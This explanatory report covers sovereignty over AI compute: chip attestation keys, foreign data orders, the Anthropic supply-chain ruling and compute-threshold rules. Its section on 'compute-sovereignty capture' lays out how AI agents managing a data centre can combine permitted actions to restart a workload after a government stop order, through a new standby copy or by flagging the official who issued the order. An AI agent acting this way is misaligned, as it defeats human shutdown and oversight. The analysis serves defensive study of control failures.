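| Approving the software | The hospitals and the laboratory | Finland, Italy, the laboratory's home country | Approve a program with a back door |
| Releasing the data keys | Each hospital | Finland, Italy | Release or withhold its own key |
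| Operating licences, if chips needed them | The chip maker or a regulator | United States, under most current proposals | Refuse to renew |

The hospitals decide who gets their keys, but they base that decision on evidence from American companies. AMD could withhold certificates if ordered to. An AMD chip's signing key changes with its firmware version, so a hospital needs a new certificate after every firmware update. Without one, it would have to keep running old firmware with known flaws or stop using the machine.

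AMD could also certify a key held on an ordinary computer, which would allow the same forgery as a key stolen with TEE.fail. The hospital might never detect the false certificate, whereas it would notice immediately if one were missing.

No government is publicly known to have forced a chip maker to certify a fake machine. The closest precedent is from February 2016, when a US magistrate ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and Apple refused. Two weeks later, a judge in New York rejected a similar request. The FBI then found another way into the attacker's phone and dropped its case, so no appeals court ruled on whether the government can make a company use its signing key.

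Governments withhold technology much more openly, through export controls and sanctions. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. A Finnish hospital is an unlikely target for sanctions, but its attestation checks would not protect it from them.

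### When two laws apply to one machine

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign order is enforceable only if an international agreement supports it, though the regulation's other grounds for transfer may still apply. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud companies to guard non-personal data against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. A US warrant for the Finnish scans could therefore force the cloud company to break either US or European law. In June 2025, a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent, though he said this had never happened.

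Attested key release makes this conflict less serious. If only the hospitals hold the keys, the company can hand over only ciphertext. The US Justice Department says the CLOUD Act itself does not require companies to decrypt data. But the company still owns the building, which gives it the physical access that attacks like TEE.fail need.

European governments have responded with rules about who controls the supplier. The European Commission's 2025 framework for buying cloud services grades suppliers from 0 to 4, and the top grade allows no critical dependence on anyone outside the EU. Taken literally, that excludes any data centre that relies on Nvidia chips. France's SecNumCloud label instead limits foreign shareholdings. S3NS, controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software under that label. This arrangement makes it harder for the US government to give orders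 to S3NS, but S3NS still needs Google's updates and foreign chips.

Courts can also disagree about deletion. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. EU law gives people a right to erasure. It makes an exception for legal claims, but how far that exception applies to foreign cases is debatable. OpenAI objected to the order on privacy grounds, and that autumn the court ended the requirement to keep new chats.

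A trusted execution environment can't resolve a dispute like this. If the hospitals' approved program destroys its session keys every night, it will do so even after an order to preserve the data. If the program can keep the keys when a court orders it, the hospitals can't promise patients that deletion is certain. The programmers could make the system stop whenever two authorities disagree, but then either authority could shut it down.

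### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made less powerful to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

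Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so its complaint is weak evidence about the H20. It is better evidence of how governments react to the prospect of foreign control, because Congress had not passed any tracking law. Nvidia would find it hard to prove its denial. Even if it published the whole design, Chinese engineers would have to check that the factory had followed it, and no single method can yet do that reliably.

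If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the US could require chips to have a location check, and China could ban them because of it. A supplier could then obey both countries only by not selling those chips in China.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the department excluded Claude from its supply chain as a security risk. On 25 September the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

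The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function, among other things. The majority held that the definition does not require a bad motive. It "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," the court wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

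Miller and Swift (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the court it loses access to Claude once the department deploys it and has no "kill switch". The law firm Jones Walker quotes an earlier finding by a federal judge in California that the company "has no ability to access, alter, or shut down the deployed model" inside the government's secure systems. The appeals court responded that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The court also said that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested.

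Remote attestation could have settled only part of this argument. It could have shown that nobody had altered the department's copy of Claude since approval, but not how that copy would respond to an unexpected request or whether the next version would be acceptable.

The ruling concerns a US procurement law and doesn't discuss chips. But a company that signs a chip's firmware or renews its operating licence can deny the chip's function much more directly than Anthropic can. Under the majority's reading, such a chip would probably count as a supply-chain risk if someone the US government distrusts held the keys. Other governments could apply the same reasoning to chips whose keys are held by Americans.

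The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that the department could force Anthropic's replacement to choose between accepting the department's terms and being labelled a threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

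The Northern District of California, however, set aside a second designation, made under a different law, in August as unlawful retaliation. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with that result under the second law's narrower definition.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The exclusion remains in effect for now, and the Clearinghouse litigation database entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

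### How harmless permissions can defeat a stop order

A government could also lose control of computing without any hostile supplier or foreign state being involved. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) model this in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* for data centres where AI agents manage scheduling, security and identity checks. They define capture as occurring when a control that civilian authorities had declared essential, such as the ability to stop a workload, fails and no independent way to restore it remains. The authorities keep their legal powers and may still own the chips.

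To use the definition, the authorities must first state what they need to be able to do, to which workloads, how fast and for how long. They must also list the failures the control has to survive and the evidence that would show it worked. A backup counts as independent only if the agents can't change or block any part of it. A backup that relies on the same identity system as the main controls doesn't qualify.

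The model starts just after a government has lawfully stopped a dangerous workload. Five agents run the data centre, each with a few narrow permissions, and two chains of permitted actions can restart the workload:

1. The scheduling agent labels the workload critical and creates a standby copy. The stop order covers only copies that existed when the government issued it, so the continuity agent, whose job is to keep critical services running, can start the new copy.
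2. The planning agent labels the workload critical. The cyber-defence agent flags the official who issued the stop as suspicious, which cancels the order, and the continuity agent restarts the original.

No agent can restart the workload alone from the starting position. The five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents, and 10 of these can restart it. Eight of the 10 contain both the scheduling and continuity agents. The other two contain the planning, cyber-defence and continuity agents but not the scheduling agent.

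Emergency powers combine in the same way. The model has four, each approved by a different office. No single power is enough for a restart, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are, so an office that reviews only its own power would find nothing wrong.

Better monitoring and a separate login would let officials see the restarted workload and stop it again, but the continuity agent could still restart it. A lasting fix has to restrict restarts. The strongest version in the model records the stop where agents can't change it, applies it to copies and successors, and blocks any restart it can't confirm is allowed. It would also block legitimate work during an outage of the central register.

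Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand, without code or an experiment, which is feasible because the model has only 36 reachable states under the full set of emergency powers. The model proves that checking each agent separately can miss a dangerous combination, since one valid counterexample is enough, but it can't show how often real data centres have such combinations. Its agents follow fixed rules and never plan or learn, and it includes no deadlines, so it demonstrates a step towards capture but not capture itself.

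The first chain is more realistic, because Kubernetes, the cluster manager, does restart whatever its settings require to be running. The second depends on an invented rule that flagging an official cancels that official's orders. Either chain could pass an attestation check, since all five agents could be running exactly the software that the authorities approved.

### Rules that governments have adopted

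The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches $10^{25}$ training operations or the developer knows that it will. The developer can estimate the figure as

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. The run described earlier, with 10,000 H100s working for 29 days at 40% utilisation, comes to about $10^{25}$. If the developer put utilisation at 30%, the estimate would be $7.5\times10^{24}$ and the model would fall below the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept a margin of error of 30%. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and impose fines, but it has no meter of its own.

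The main US arrangement is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

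| Rule | Evidence used now | What a machine could check | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act threshold | The developer's estimate | The number of operations, with new chips | Which runs belong to one model, and how dangerous it is |
| White House accord | Company controls and outside audits | That the audited model is the one customers use | Whether the controls are good enough |
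| EU limits on foreign data orders | The cloud company's legal review | Which machine received a key | Whether an order is valid |

Governments seldom explain why they prefer reports and audits to hardware, but one likely reason is time. The accord gave companies about three months to find auditors, while chips with secure meters would take years to develop and spread. Another likely reason is that the infrastructure for reporting already exists. Ansari notes that a 2023 US executive order imposed reporting duties on developers and large cloud providers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but Ansari considers it proof that governments can administer such duties. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing. In cooperative settings, software has used this kind of data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically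 tested it against customers who disguise their work.

Audits also allow a developer to explain an unusual training run to the auditor or challenge a fine in court, whereas a chip would enforce a limit before the developer could argue its case. Audit reports go to the government's own officials, but enforcement in hardware could depend on keys held in another country.

Reporting works best when a government can punish false reports. The EU can fine a company that sells models in Europe, but it has no such power over a rival state that hides a training run in a military data centre.

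### Sharing control

Several states could share a licensing key and approve each licence with threshold signatures. Ansari cites a proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and an accompanying international agency, but neither exists. Sharing the licensing key would achieve little on its own. If five governments signed the licences but Nvidia alone signed the firmware, the US government could order Nvidia to release firmware that skips the licence check. The governments would have to share the firmware key as well, which carries the risk, described earlier, of deadlock over urgent security fixes.

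Open designs would let engineers in every country look for backdoors. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend building the guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for a hardware root of trust. A security processor is also simpler than an AI chip, so more countries might be able to make one. But the hospital would still have to trust that its chip matched the published design, and publishing a design doesn't change who holds the signing keys.

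A national verifier would shift more power. Finland could run a verification service, set minimum firmware versions and store its own copies of AMD's certificates. It could also inspect each machine and sign a second certificate for it, much as TEE Anchor allows. If the hospital required both certificates, a false one from AMD would no longer be enough to get the scans, but either AMD or the Finnish agency could stop the machine by refusing to sign. If the hospital accepted either certificate, one refusal wouldn't stop the machine, but one false certificate from either signer would be enough to get the scans. The hospital has to decide whether it is more afraid of forgery or of being cut off. National verifiers could also disagree. If Finland approved an update and Italy rejected it, their joint project would stop.

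An appeal process would protect owners against mistakes and political pressure, but courts are slow compared with AI training. Even on an expedited schedule, the appeals court took until 25 September to rule on the Pentagon's 3 March decision about Claude. Those 206 days are enough for seven consecutive training runs of $10^{25}$ operations on the 10,000-chip cluster. If an appeal suspended enforcement, the developer could finish all seven before losing the case. If it didn't, a developer who was in the right would lose almost seven months. In Anthropic's case, the court refused in April to suspend the exclusion.

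Hospitals would also need an emergency override, so that a licensing dispute couldn't shut down machines that doctors rely on. Whoever controls the override can bypass every other rule. Sahoo and Shenk suggest that emergency powers should expire unless someone other than the holder renews them, but warn that safeguards can concentrate power in emergency committees.

A small override would be safer. Permission to run 100 H100s for a week at 40% utilisation would allow about $2.4\times10^{22}$ operations, which is less than 0.3% of the EU threshold but would keep a hospital's models running. A developer who collected about 400 such permissions could reach the threshold, so somebody would have to count them across every country that issued them.
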